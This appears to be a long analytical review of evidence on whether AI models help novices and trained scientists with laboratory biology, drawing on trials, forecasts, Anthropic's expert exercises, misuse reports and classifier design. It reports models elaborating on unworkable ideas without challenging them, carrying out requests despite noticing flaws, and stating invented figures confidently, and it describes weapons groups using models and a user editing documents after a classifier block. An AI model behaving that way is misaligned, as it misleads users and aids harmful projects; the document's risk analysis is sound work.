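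Participants worked alone on five tasks: micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Cell culture, cloning and virus production were the core tasks because together they model building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody went through the whole process.

The organisers told participants what to achieve but not how. Participants had to find their own procedure and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. They therefore needed help both before their first attempt and after a failure, and those in the model group could ask the model for it at any time.

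Hong and colleagues registered their main measure, success at all three core tasks, before the trial began, so they couldn't pick a more favorable one afterwards. The scientists who assessed the samples received them mixed together and didn't know who had used a model. The participants knew whether they had used one, which is unavoidable in this kind of trial.

### How many people finished

Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

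| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 | 4 points |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 14 points |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 | −3 points |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 | 6 points |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | 1.58 | 4 points |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | −1 point |

The largest ratios come from the tasks with the fewest successes. For RNA quantification, the ratio of 1.58 is based on eight successes against five. The overall result is just as fragile, since the model group would have been ahead with two more successes.

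The 95% confidence interval for the overall ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut people's chances by three quarters or more than doubled them. The range is much narrower in percentage points, from a loss of 9.9 to a gain of 6.9. The trial therefore provides little information about the ratio, but it is fairly good evidence against a large absolute gain from the models of that time.

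Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish. Far fewer did, and they later calculated that this left the trial with only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of finishing.

After seeing the results, the researchers fitted a statistical model that combined all five tasks and allowed for differences in skill between people. They estimated that access to language models raises success on a typical task of this kind 1.4-fold, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% chance that the effect is positive. Starting from a 6.6% success rate, that would be nearly three extra successes per hundred people.

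The same calculation gives a ratio of 1.3 for the three core tasks together, although the researchers observed 0.79. The estimate is higher because the calculation attributes the poor cloning result partly to chance and draws on the better results from other tasks. This is reasonable if the models helped to a similar degree on every task, but less so if they gave particularly bad advice about cloning, and there is now some evidence that they did.

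The strongest evidence of a real gain comes from cell culture. Half of the model group had succeeded by day 31, compared with day 45 for the internet group, and on average people with models succeeded about six days sooner. If models made no difference, chance would produce a lead in success rates at least as large as the one observed about 6% of the time (P = 0.059). That figure includes only leads in the models' favour, and a test that also allowed for models lowering success rates would give roughly 10%.

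Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, at 80% against 62.5%, and statistically significant on the same one-sided test. But people may have stayed or left partly because of how the work was going, and the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks. A modest gain in cell culture is likely but not certain.

More than half of the internet group also succeeded at cell culture, although people traditionally learn the necessary skills from a mentor. This supports SecureBio's claim that beginners can pick up basic laboratory techniques without supervision. The internet group's high success rate also left less room for the models to improve results.

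People who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning had nearly twice the odds of succeeding at cell culture. Having the models improved the odds by about as much (a factor of 1.8). This comparison is rough, because the researchers gave the reasoning test only at the end and only to 127 people. Having some background in biology didn't predict success, and neither did using the models more.

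### What forecasters had expected

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the answers in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| Who | Forecast, internet only | Forecast, with models |
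|---|---|---|
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecaster expected about 21 of the 77 people with models to finish, but only four did. The forecast gain of 15 points is well outside the range consistent with the trial's results. The low numbers don't fully explain the forecasters' error, but they make it impossible to say whether the models helped a little.

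Virologists' forecasts of how many beginners would finish were the least accurate. This is surprising because specialists often warn that outsiders underestimate the difficulty. Virologists expected three in ten people with only the internet to complete the sequence. They may have been thinking mostly of their own students, who have teachers. The groups of forecasters were small and their answers varied a lot, so the ranking of virologists below superforecasters is tentative.

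After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters again estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a future trial in which 25% of people with models succeeded and 5% of those without them did, they gave a median of 0.7%.

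So a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would only about double their estimate of the risk. This may be partly because the question also covered accidental releases, which better-equipped novices would hardly affect.

### Evidence of help before the first attempt

Final success is a crude measure when so few people reach it. Hong and colleagues therefore split the four main tasks into 22 steps, from starting work to final success, and recorded how far each person got. People with models started the tasks in greater numbers, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps. The exception was the last step of cloning. (Active Site's own summary counts 16 of 17 steps, with the same exception.)

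These results are weaker than they seem, because only someone who has passed one step can pass the next. A group that gets more people through the early steps will tend to stay ahead at later ones, even if it receives no further help. The 22 steps are therefore closer to four pieces of evidence, one for each task. For each task, the researchers put the probability that models helped people get further at between 81% and 96%.

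In this trial, people could choose which tasks to work on, and more of those with models began. This is the best evidence from any laboratory trial for the instructions view, which depends on the claim that many people never begin. Planning studies can't test that claim. However, all the participants had already agreed to spend eight weeks in a laboratory for pay, with equipment and materials provided. A model might make less difference to someone at home who has none of these, or more difference if that person mainly lacks confidence.

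In their conversations with the models, participants got usable step-by-step instructions for routine procedures such as cell culture. In cloning, people with models sent in their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but they got the request right at about the same rate, because the models often recommended the wrong materials.

### Evidence of help after a failure

If models are good at troubleshooting, people who use them should need fewer attempts. In cell culture the median was three attempts with models and four without. In micropipetting the medians were five and eight, a difference Hong and colleagues don't count as significant. For the other three tasks the median was two in both groups.

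Better instructions could also reduce the number of attempts. Suppose that without a model each attempt at a task has a 25% chance of working, so people need four attempts on average. Better instructions might raise that chance to 33% for every attempt, which lowers the average to three. Better troubleshooting might leave the first attempt at 25% but raise every later one to 37.5%, which also lowers the average to three. Only the success rate of first attempts would distinguish the two. The published results don't give that rate, and with groups this small, a difference between 25% and 33% would be hard to detect.

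Another way to check whether a model helps people after a setback is to follow those who had succeeded only partly. Hong and colleagues set a milestone short of full success for each task. In three tasks nobody could finish without passing the milestone, so the figures for those tasks show how many of the people who reached it went on to finish.

| Task | Internet only: finished, of those who reached the milestone | With models: finished, of those who reached the milestone |
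|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 42 of 49 (86%) | 53 of 58 (91%) |
| Molecular cloning | 14 of 18 (78%) | 12 of 22 (55%) |
| RNA quantification | 5 of 7 (71%) | 8 of 14 (57%) |

More people reached the milestones in the model group than in the internet group, but those who reached them with models were no more likely to finish. Across the three tasks, 82% of the internet group's milestones led to success, compared with 78% of the model group's. The models seem to have helped earlier in the work.

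This is suggestive, but the comparison is no longer randomized. If models helped some weaker participants reach the milestone, those participants would lower the later success rate even if the models kept helping them. The numbers for cloning and RNA quantification are also very small. People often failed several times before reaching a milestone, so the models' early help may still include a good deal of troubleshooting.

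Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so some of the model group's lead in virus production came from its greater success at the earlier task. Among the people who had succeeded at cell culture, 26% of those with models and 21% of those without went on to produce the virus. Counting only these people lowers the ratio between the two groups' success rates from 1.5 to about 1.2.

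Photographs should matter more for troubleshooting than for planning, because people can photograph a failed result only after they have tried. Forty percent of the model group seem never to have sent a model a photograph. The true share may be lower, because the researchers couldn't count images sent to Claude, which produced about a quarter of the text that participants got from models. Luca Righetti, a co-author who works at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, thinks images may be useful for troubleshooting but says more data is needed.

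Participants' opinions were consistent with the milestone results. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to see them as less useful, while people without them grew more convinced that a model would have helped. Both groups reported similar frustration and effort throughout, so general discouragement doesn't explain the difference. In the second week most people were still finding out what to do, and by the eighth they had weeks of failures behind them, so the model group's confidence would be expected to fall if models helped more with the early work. But the work also got harder over time, and the model group did better at cell culture despite its doubts.

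Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn things like sterile technique, or how healthy cells look, better from a demonstration than from text. Seeing a correct result in a video helps beginners check their own results as well as learn technique. They can't get feedback on their own dish from a video, but many participants apparently didn't ask the models for that either.

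Hong and colleagues warn that they can't cleanly separate the effect of the models from the effects of timing, earlier tasks and what people chose to work on. They also can't tell how much of the benefit came from instructions and how much from troubleshooting, because nobody had a model for only one of the two.

### First and second attempts at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* records first and second attempts separately, but for only ten people, all employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done laboratory biology. Five had only the internet, and the other five had the internet and OpenAI's o1. Each person could try a common three-day procedure twice.

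On the first attempt, three people in the model group completed all three days, compared with one in the internet group. Two people in the model group and four in the internet group tried again, and half of those in each group succeeded, bringing the totals to four and three.

The model's entire lead therefore came from first attempts. With groups of five, chance alone would produce a first-attempt lead at least that large about one time in four. But experts helped stuck participants in both groups, which may have hidden any advantage the model had in troubleshooting.

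The pilot also shows why people need to check their results. In a final laboratory test of what each finisher had made, the researchers found that one person in each group who had passed every stage did not have the intended product. Neither could have learned this from a chat about how the work had gone, and someone working alone might have no access to such a test. Counting only confirmed products, the model group led two to one after the first attempts and three to two after the second.

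Even correct advice can be hard to use at a lab bench. Some participants complained that o1's answers were so long that sifting through them slowed the work down.

In both this study and Anthropic's 2024 pilot, people with only the internet did well, which left little room for a model to help. Active Site's trial had the opposite problem with its harder tasks, which hardly anyone finished. Cell culture fell between these extremes and has the clearest evidence of a benefit. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues called the evidence on uplift in laboratory tasks mixed, which still seems fair.

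### Bad advice or clumsy hands

People disagreed about why the models had helped so little. Sceptics of AI risk saw the result as confirmation that tacit knowledge holds beginners back, while others thought the models weren't good enough yet. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND investigated this using the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) concentrated on the choices participants had to make in the cloning task before they did any laboratory work.

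Many people with models requested several options for materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. The original analysis counted these requests as correct, so it found that 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials had asked for the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, which made the failures look like a lack of hands-on skill. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore went by what people had written in their notebooks about their last attempt.

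| Stage of the cloning task | People with models |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used a workable choice of materials | 33 |
| Also used a workable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and didn't succeed, 31 were working from a plan that couldn't have worked. The other 17 had a workable plan but failed to carry it out in the lab. The recount also weakens one of the 22 steps in the original analysis, because "requested the correct materials" included people who went on to use the wrong ones.

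These choices come before any physical work, so bad advice about them is a failure of instructions, but it was also a failure of troubleshooting. The notebooks record each person's last attempt before giving up or running out of time. Anyone who had already failed with a bad plan could have asked what was wrong, and a good adviser would have re-examined the plan. Either the models didn't do that, or the participants didn't ask in a way that prompted it. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the models answered poorly written questions badly, much as people with medical problems got worse answers when they left out relevant details.

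It is hard to say how much the bad advice lowered the success rate. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 41% succeeded. If everyone who requested materials had had a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 people would have finished, or 32% of the group instead of 16%. That would also have been well above the internet group's 18%. But 25 is probably too high, since people who got the plan right were presumably more careful or more able than the rest. Rodriguez and colleagues similarly say that the success rate for the hands-on stage "could be as high as" 41%.

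Not every wrong choice came from a model. Some people may have misread good advice or ignored it. The counts above cover only the model group, so they don't show how often people made the same mistakes with the internet alone. SecureBio had already argued that people exaggerate how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is, and this reading of the trial favors that position. Still, the counts come from the notebooks, and they make it hard to attribute most of the failures in this task to poor manual skill.

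Seventeen of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed, so laboratory work remained a serious obstacle. Troubleshooting should have helped these people most. Mid-2025 models had already beaten most virologists on written questions about failed experiments, but that wasn't enough for these people to finish. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, cautions that a model's ability to find errors added to a published protocol isn't direct evidence that it can help a user whose experiment has failed.

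### Models from 2026

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025, and they expect that future trials could find more uplift. Their evidence covers the quality of the advice but not what people would do with it.

If that improvement carried over to the laboratory, much of it would count as better instructions, since most of the failed plans were wrong from the start. More people might then have a sound plan but get stuck carrying it out, and troubleshooting would be more useful to them. The trial can't show whether newer models would help at that stage.

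The forecasters were much more cautious. After seeing the 2025 results, but before the transcript study came out, they expected 7% of people with models to finish the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. In 2025, a third of the people with models who completed cloning also completed the other two core tasks. If fixing the plans doubled the number who completed cloning, and a third of them again finished everything, the overall rate would be about 10%. That is higher than the forecast for 2026, but it depends on the optimistic 41% figure, and a trial of the same size probably could not distinguish it from the internet group's 6.6%.

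No laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models appears to be public yet, and in November Rodriguez and colleagues still described such trials as future work. Righetti, writing for METR, explains part of the delay. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people full time for more than a year, and AI companies released four new frontier models during it.

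## What people with existing skills or weapons projects gain

Seventeen beginners in Active Site's trial had a workable plan for the cloning task and still failed in the lab. Trained biologists already have the manual skills those beginners lacked. They can also describe a failed experiment accurately and are more likely to recognise a bad suggestion, so some researchers expect them to gain more from a model than novices. Others expect them to gain less, because they already know most of what a model could tell them.

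### Precise questions and fewer gaps

The argument that skilled people gain more than beginners is that using a model well takes some knowledge of the subject. Beginners leave out details that the model needs and believe answers they should reject. In September 2026, Anthropic described how scientists on its in-house fellowship tried to design a harmful biological agent with Claude Mythos 5.1. The model helped them separate good ideas from weak ones, but they had to use their own expertise to phrase questions that produced useful answers.

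Knowledge also helps people reject bad answers. Chemists who tested Claude Mythos 5 for Anthropic in June 2026 found that it presented invented figures as confidently as sourced ones, and that they could tell them apart only by recalculating them. Outside biology testers found that the model often noticed a scientific flaw in a request but carried out the request anyway. A specialist might already know about the flaw, while a novice would receive a detailed plan containing it. The chemistry testers concluded that the model gave more help to users with more expertise.

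Trained people may gain less from a model because they have fewer gaps to fill, and already have colleagues, journals and instruments to help fill them. More than a dozen experts tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and according to Anthropic, several independently concluded that the model helps most where the user knows least. One expert warned that this impression may arise partly because people find it hard to recognise errors outside their own field.

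Anthropic asked its experts to rate uplift from 0 to 4. A 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields, a 3 means it is like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means it offers insights few experts could provide. In April the median rating was 2, two biologists gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4. In September the biologists' median was still 2, while two of the three chemists gave a 3 and the third gave a 0. These are opinions from small panels with no comparison group, but they suggest that specialists mostly gain time.

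Both arguments could apply to the same person. Someone with a doctorate in biology who works just outside their speciality has much to learn, and also knows enough to ask sensible questions and distrust some of the answers. People like that may gain more than either complete novices or leading specialists.

### Test scores and finished projects

People disagree partly because they measure different things. Suppose a project requires 20 pieces of knowledge, all correct. A novice has 2 of them and a trained user has 14. With only the internet, each finds any missing piece half of the time. A model gets each missing piece right 80% of the time, and a careful trained user corrects half of its mistakes.

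| User | Average share right, internet only | Average share right, with model | Chance that all 20 are right, internet only | Chance that all 20 are right, with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 55% | 82% | under 0.001% | 1.8% |
| Trained user who accepts every answer | 85% | 94% | 1.6% | 26.2% |
| Trained user who corrects half of the mistakes | 85% | 97% | 1.6% | 53.1% |

The novice gains 27 points in the average share right, and the trained user gains only 9 or 12. But the novice's chance of getting everything right rises by less than 2 points, while the trained user's rises by about 25 or 52. Written tests mark each answer separately, so they tend to show large gains for novices, who more than tripled their accuracy when they had models. The chance of getting everything right is a closer match for a weapons project, because one wrong piece may be enough to stop it.

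The numbers are invented. The example probably overstates the trained user's gain, because the pieces an expert lacks are likely to be the hardest ones, which a model is also more likely to get wrong. If the model did no better than the internet on those six pieces, it would add nothing for the trained user and almost nothing for the novice, who needs the same six and twelve more.

But novices are far more numerous than trained people. With a model that was right 80% of the time, novices as a group would gain more successes if more than about 14 of them tried for every trained user who did. With a model that was right only 60% of the time, it would take more than 300 novices per trained user. With one that was right 99% of the time, a novice would get everything right 83% of the time and a trained user 94%, so novices, as the larger group, would almost certainly gain more.

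On these assumptions, trained users benefit first and novices catch up as models become reliable, which is a good reason to treat gains among experts as an early warning. That order doesn't show that experts are the greater danger, because the danger also depends on how many people in each group want to cause harm. Few trained biologists do, but the FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, and the head of Aum Shinrikyo's biological work had graduate training.

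### Plans written by PhD biologists

Anthropic tested trained users more directly in a planning study with Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons or biodefence, had 16 hours over three days to write a complete laboratory procedure for a difficult piece of published virology. Graders marked each plan out of 96 points and checked it for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail.

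The study had 28 participants. Six had only the internet, ten had the older model Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview. Anthropic also compared them with participants from an earlier trial of Claude Opus 4.5. The study is sometimes described as having 33 participants, but that count includes five runs in which the model worked without a person.

| Who wrote the plan | Number of plans | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
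|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better plans than those with only the internet, but the size of the gain is less clear. Second-hand readings of Anthropic's chart put the average score at about 64% of the available points with Mythos Preview and either 27% or 37% with only the internet, a ratio of about 2.4 or 1.7. The readings may differ because the chart also covers the earlier trial, which had its own control group.

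Nobody produced a complete plan. The best one written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, and Anthropic had said beforehand that it would consider an average below 1.8 notable. How much four remaining errors matter depends on how many the person can find and fix, as in the earlier ten-step example. Anthropic also warns that even a perfect written procedure would leave a large gap between having the plan and carrying it out, which is difficult for experts too.

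The comparison with the model alone fits poorly with the argument that trained users gain more by rejecting bad answers. If the biologists had caught many of the model's errors, their plans should have been better than the ones it wrote without them, but they had slightly more critical failures on average. However, there were only five model-only runs, and the model had more tools in those runs. The biologists also weren't specialists in this kind of work, so the result is better evidence about general scientific training than about deep expertise.

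Comparisons between models are even less reliable. People with Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than people with the older Opus 4.5, but the newer model probably wasn't worse at the task. Anthropic points out that the Opus 4.5 group had four days to complete it instead of three. If a schedule change or ordinary variation between small groups can move the average by a whole error, some of Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 may have the same cause.

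In a second exercise, ten PhD-level biologists spent up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview developing a scenario for a biological catastrophe. This exercise had no internet-only group for comparison. Independent experts judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They also noticed that when participants proposed ideas that couldn't work, the model sometimes elaborated on them without questioning the premise.

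### Generalists against specialists

Anthropic has also compared biologists with different amounts of relevant expertise on a defensive task. Each team consisted of a biologist with a doctorate and someone skilled at using language models. The teams had 16 hours to work out how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Some of the biologists specialised in plant disease and others were general microbiologists.

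In the June test with Mythos 5, three specialist teams competed against three generalist teams, and two of the specialists were world-leading experts. Two generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. In the September test with Mythos 5.1, two specialist teams scored slightly higher overall than three generalist teams, but the strongest generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The graders couldn't reliably tell specialist submissions from generalist ones.

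The June result may be due to chance, since generalists would take the first two places one time in five if the two kinds of team were equally good. Every team in both tests used a model, so we can't tell whether the model closed the gap or whether the gap would have been small anyway in a two-day planning task. Seven of the nine participants who answered in September thought the task impossible without the model, but they hadn't tried it that way.

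Anthropic interprets the September test as showing that generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise, while specialists kept a small edge because they could spot technical details and steer the model towards alternatives. One such detail was a trade-off between several disease-resistance genes that the model hadn't mentioned. This supports both sides of the argument, since the generalists had more to learn and seem to have learned much of it, while the specialists gained something they could only get by being able to challenge the model.

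Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.2 from a November exercise that included a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria. A team with expertise in those viruses wrote the highest-rated report, but no report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Across the three exercises, specialists had at most a modest advantage, and in the latest one, even the best plans from trained people looked hard to carry out.

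The clearest claim in these exercises is that AI tools save time. Graders estimated that the June teams' plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI tools. In November, graders estimated that reproducing the work done with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. A later model is unlikely to have saved people so much less time than Mythos 5, so the gap between 72.5 and 15 probably reflects differences in the tasks and graders. All of these estimates are guesses, since nobody did the work without AI. They still imply large savings, because the participants worked for 16 hours.

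An outside review, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably can't replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new weapon. But it objects that this conclusion relies on subjective judgements from possibly fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic disclosed no outside check of its chemical and biological assessment. Anthropic's tests may also understate what models can do with more time and computing power.

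The balance could shift as models improve. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Claude Fable 5 can now beat experts on some highly complex biological tasks. On such tasks, experts may benefit less from overruling the model, and doing so may even hurt their results, as it seemed to for the novices who did better when they deferred to the models. Mythos 5.1's mistakes suggest that this hasn't happened on all tasks. When it scaled up a process, testers found errors of tenfold or more, the kind a trained person can catch with a rough calculation.

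### Nobody has tested experts at the bench

All of this evidence comes from the planning stage, so the help counts as instructions by definition, even when it covers problems that might come up later. For example, the chemists who tested Mythos 5 valued its help with standard procedures partly because it included corrections for known points of failure.

The argument that troubleshooting matters most is strongest for trained users. Testing it would require a laboratory trial in which experienced scientists did the same physical work with and without a model. Nobody had published such a trial by mid-2026, and none seems to have appeared by early December. OpenAI's project with Red Queen Bio comes closest, but it had no group working without the model.

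A trial with experts is harder to run than one with beginners. Most beginners start with almost no skill, so randomly chosen groups are fairly similar. One experienced biologist may have twenty years of practice in a technique that another has never used, and such differences could easily hide a model's effect in a small trial. Anthropic said in April that it was supporting longer studies of how tacit knowledge and laboratory skills affect risk, but didn't say whether they would include experts.

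### What weapons projects asked for

Without a trial, the nearest evidence about trained users and physical failures comes from actual misuse of a model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes cases the company found on its own platform between December 2025 and August 2026. Six involved conventional weapons and five involved biology. In the four cases of direct weapons development, the users already had expertise and access to hardware. The biology users were working scientists. None of the eleven cases involved a novice trying to make a first weapon.

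| User | What Claude mainly did | Kind of help |
|---|---|---|
| Yemen-based rocket group | Wrote and reviewed software, then helped investigate a failed test | Doing the work, validation, troubleshooting |
| China-based user with a naval weapons proposal | Drafted the proposal and criticised it | Doing the work, validation |
| Russia-based drone developers | Wrote and tested software | Doing the work, validation |
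| China-based user working on electronic warfare | Built software and revised it over 12 versions | Doing the work, optimisation |
| Russia-based buyer | Looked for suppliers and drafted documents | Procurement |
| China-based analyst | Gathered and summarised public information | Research |
| Biology, first case | Edited research documents, after a classifier had blocked a grant application | Writing |
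| Biology, second case | Helped plan studies, analyse data and decide which experiments to do first | Instructions, data analysis, writing |
| Biology, third case | Drafted a grant application, including the experimental design | Instructions, writing |
| Biology, fourth case | Helped compile a collection of toxins and software to improve on them | Research, optimisation |
| Biology, fifth case | Helped redesign toxins on a computer and write progress reports | Optimisation, writing |

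The labels in the table are based on Anthropic's short descriptions, which leave out most of the conversations, so some are debatable. Only one description clearly involves troubleshooting after a physical failure.

A group in northern Yemen that was working on a guided rocket and two longer-range missile projects used Claude in place of human software engineers. It ran several copies at once and gave them separate jobs, such as writing code, doing research and reviewing the code. The group then test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group returned to Claude to find out why.

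This is good evidence that people with a weapons project want help with troubleshooting and quickly turn to a model for it. It doesn't show that they got a correct diagnosis. Anthropic doesn't report what caused the failure or whether a later test went better, and it has no evidence that the group produced a working weapon. It blocked many, but not all, of the group's requests. The group had also built simulation tools that work without Claude, so it would keep some of its progress after losing access.

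Claude gave the group most of its help before the launch. Much of that help was neither instructions nor troubleshooting, because in the four development cases Claude did a large part of the work itself instead of advising a person who did it. Someone who delegates a piece of software doesn't need to learn how to write it, so the gain depends less on what the user can learn than on whether the user can tell if the result is good.

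Software is also much easier to test repeatedly than laboratory work. A program can run on a simulator many times a day, and errors often show up at once. This is close to the favourable case in the five-step example, where the person gets several tries and notices every failure. A model that writes code can therefore do a lot of troubleshooting before anybody builds anything. A launch is slower and more expensive than a simulation, and it can fail for reasons the simulation left out.

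The Yemen case also bears on the historians' claim that weapons work needs teams that combine their knowledge. A small group may need fewer people if it gives several engineering jobs to copies of one model. But the copies had only the information about the hardware that the group gave them, and the first reported physical test still went wrong.

A model can also help with validation. Another user, whom Anthropic believes is associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer, used Claude to write a technical proposal of more than 200 pages for a naval weapons system. After each draft, the user told Claude to act as a hostile expert reviewer, then used the criticisms to improve the next version. Anthropic thinks this sped up what would normally be a slow round of human reviews.

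Anthropic's testers repeatedly found that its models tend to elaborate on doubtful ideas instead of questioning them. Asking for criticism may partly make up for this weakness and takes little expertise, but knowing which criticisms to act on takes a lot. The reviewer was also judging a proposal meant to win approval, which can be persuasive even if the system it describes doesn't work.

### Five cases in biology

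The biology cases involve planning, data analysis, computer-based design and a lot of writing. In the third case, a user had Claude draft a whole grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experiments, statistics and contingency plans. This saved a lot of time, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the application was good or whether it was funded.

The researcher in the second case exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on a virus. Anthropic's classifiers confined the work to two of its weakest models, and the company judged that the uplift was limited, mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. The researcher also discussed how to interpret results, so a little of the help may have come after an experiment, but Anthropic thinks the project was at a very early stage.

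The fourth researcher explicitly aimed to find new medicines, such as painkillers, and the fifth also described the work largely in medical terms. Both projects involved toxins that someone could in principle adapt for harm, and both belonged to state-supported research programmes. Improving a molecule on a computer counts as optimisation, but neither case includes a report that anyone made the molecules and found that they worked.

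Anthropic presents these cases as evidence that state-linked researchers are using its models for work with both peaceful and harmful applications, often in ways that break its access rules. It says it is not asserting that any of the scientists intended harm, and it does not present the cases as evidence that an attack is imminent.

Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, asked Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, whether the company had caught a weapons programme. He said "it is not possible to determine what, if any, relationship" the research had to one. All the diseases involved occur naturally in parts of the world, so studying them isn't suspicious in itself. A military institute's involvement isn't proof of an offensive programme either, since the US military also pays for research on infections that threaten its troops.

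Koblentz would want to know what the researchers had published, who funded them, what their institutions did, and whether other evidence suggested the country had an active weapons programme. He accepted that hiding one's identity to use a model can be a sign of secret weapons work. It can also mean that scientists in a country without access want the best available tools for their careers. Another specialist, who spoke to Gounder anonymously, thought the cases were compatible with that explanation.

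This uncertainty affects what the cases can tell us about weapons risk more than what they can tell us about kinds of help. Whatever their purpose, these trained people chose what to ask, and they mostly asked for help with planning, analysis and writing. That is more consistent with the testers' opinion that models mainly save experts time than with the view that trained users want a model for troubleshooting.

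### Requests, not results

Eleven cases can't show how common each kind of help is. Anthropic chose them because they were notable, and says they aren't typical of misuse. They include only what one company detected in its own products. A separate search of 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science, but Anthropic didn't say how many involved planning and how many involved troubleshooting.

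Some kinds of help are probably easier to detect than others. A grant application has to explain what the research is for, while a scientist asking about a disappointing result may have no reason to mention it. If so, the cases overstate the share of planning and writing among trained users. The classifiers also affect which cases appear, because Anthropic mostly sees what people do after it has blocked their most dangerous requests.

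Outsiders cannot check much of this account, because Anthropic withheld the names of the biology researchers, their institutions and their countries. Combs, in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, quotes a social media user who complained that the company keeps making claims nobody can verify. Anthropic has a commercial interest in appearing powerful and careful, but it also had reasons to withhold details that might endanger people or help others copy the work. The account is plausible as a record of what users requested, but Anthropic itself estimated how much the help improved their work, and it did so without a comparison group.

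The missing comparison matters most for the weapons developers, who already had skills, hardware and, in some cases, other software. Without Anthropic's models, they might have hired engineers, used a rival model or taken longer. The cases also end with Anthropic banning the accounts, so what the users went on to build is unknown. The users had only the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so the cases don't show what a weapons project could do with the stronger Fable and Mythos models that the company's testers used.

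## What each answer implies for safeguards and for the next study

Anthropic banned the accounts in its September cases, but some of those users had already received weeks of help, and the operator of one banned platform regained access within days. A safeguard that works earlier has to recognise a dangerous request when it arrives, and how well it can do that depends on whether troubleshooting or instructions add more to the risk.

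### Blocking a narrow body of content

If models add more risk by giving instructions, a company can reduce that risk a lot by blocking a small body of content. Hardly anyone has a legitimate need for a complete plan for a known weapon, so a classifier can withhold one without hindering many scientists. In September 2026 Anthropic said its biology classifier was meant to keep novices from information that would help them develop known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects.

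The two researchers who used Claude to work on toxins therefore met little resistance, which the company says was by design.

Blocking a model from giving instructions takes away only what the model would have added. Someone who has found usable instructions in print, or got them from another company's model, loses little. The blocked model may still help that person work out why an experiment failed. If troubleshooting adds more to the risk than instructions do, the safeguard then leaves the more important kind of help available.

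### Harmful requests that look ordinary

People often ask for help with failed experiments, and a question about why some cells died reads much the same whatever the cells are for. Suppose a million people a year ask a model such questions and 10 of them are working on a weapon. A classifier that catches 90% of those 10 and wrongly blocks 1% of everyone else would stop nine of them and block about 10,000 legitimate users. If only 1,000 people a year, including the same 10, ask for the narrow body of weapons content, an equally accurate classifier would stop nine and block about 10 legitimate users.

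Equal accuracy is an optimistic assumption. When harmful and harmless questions read exactly the same, a classifier that catches 90% of the harmful ones will also block 90% of the harmless ones.

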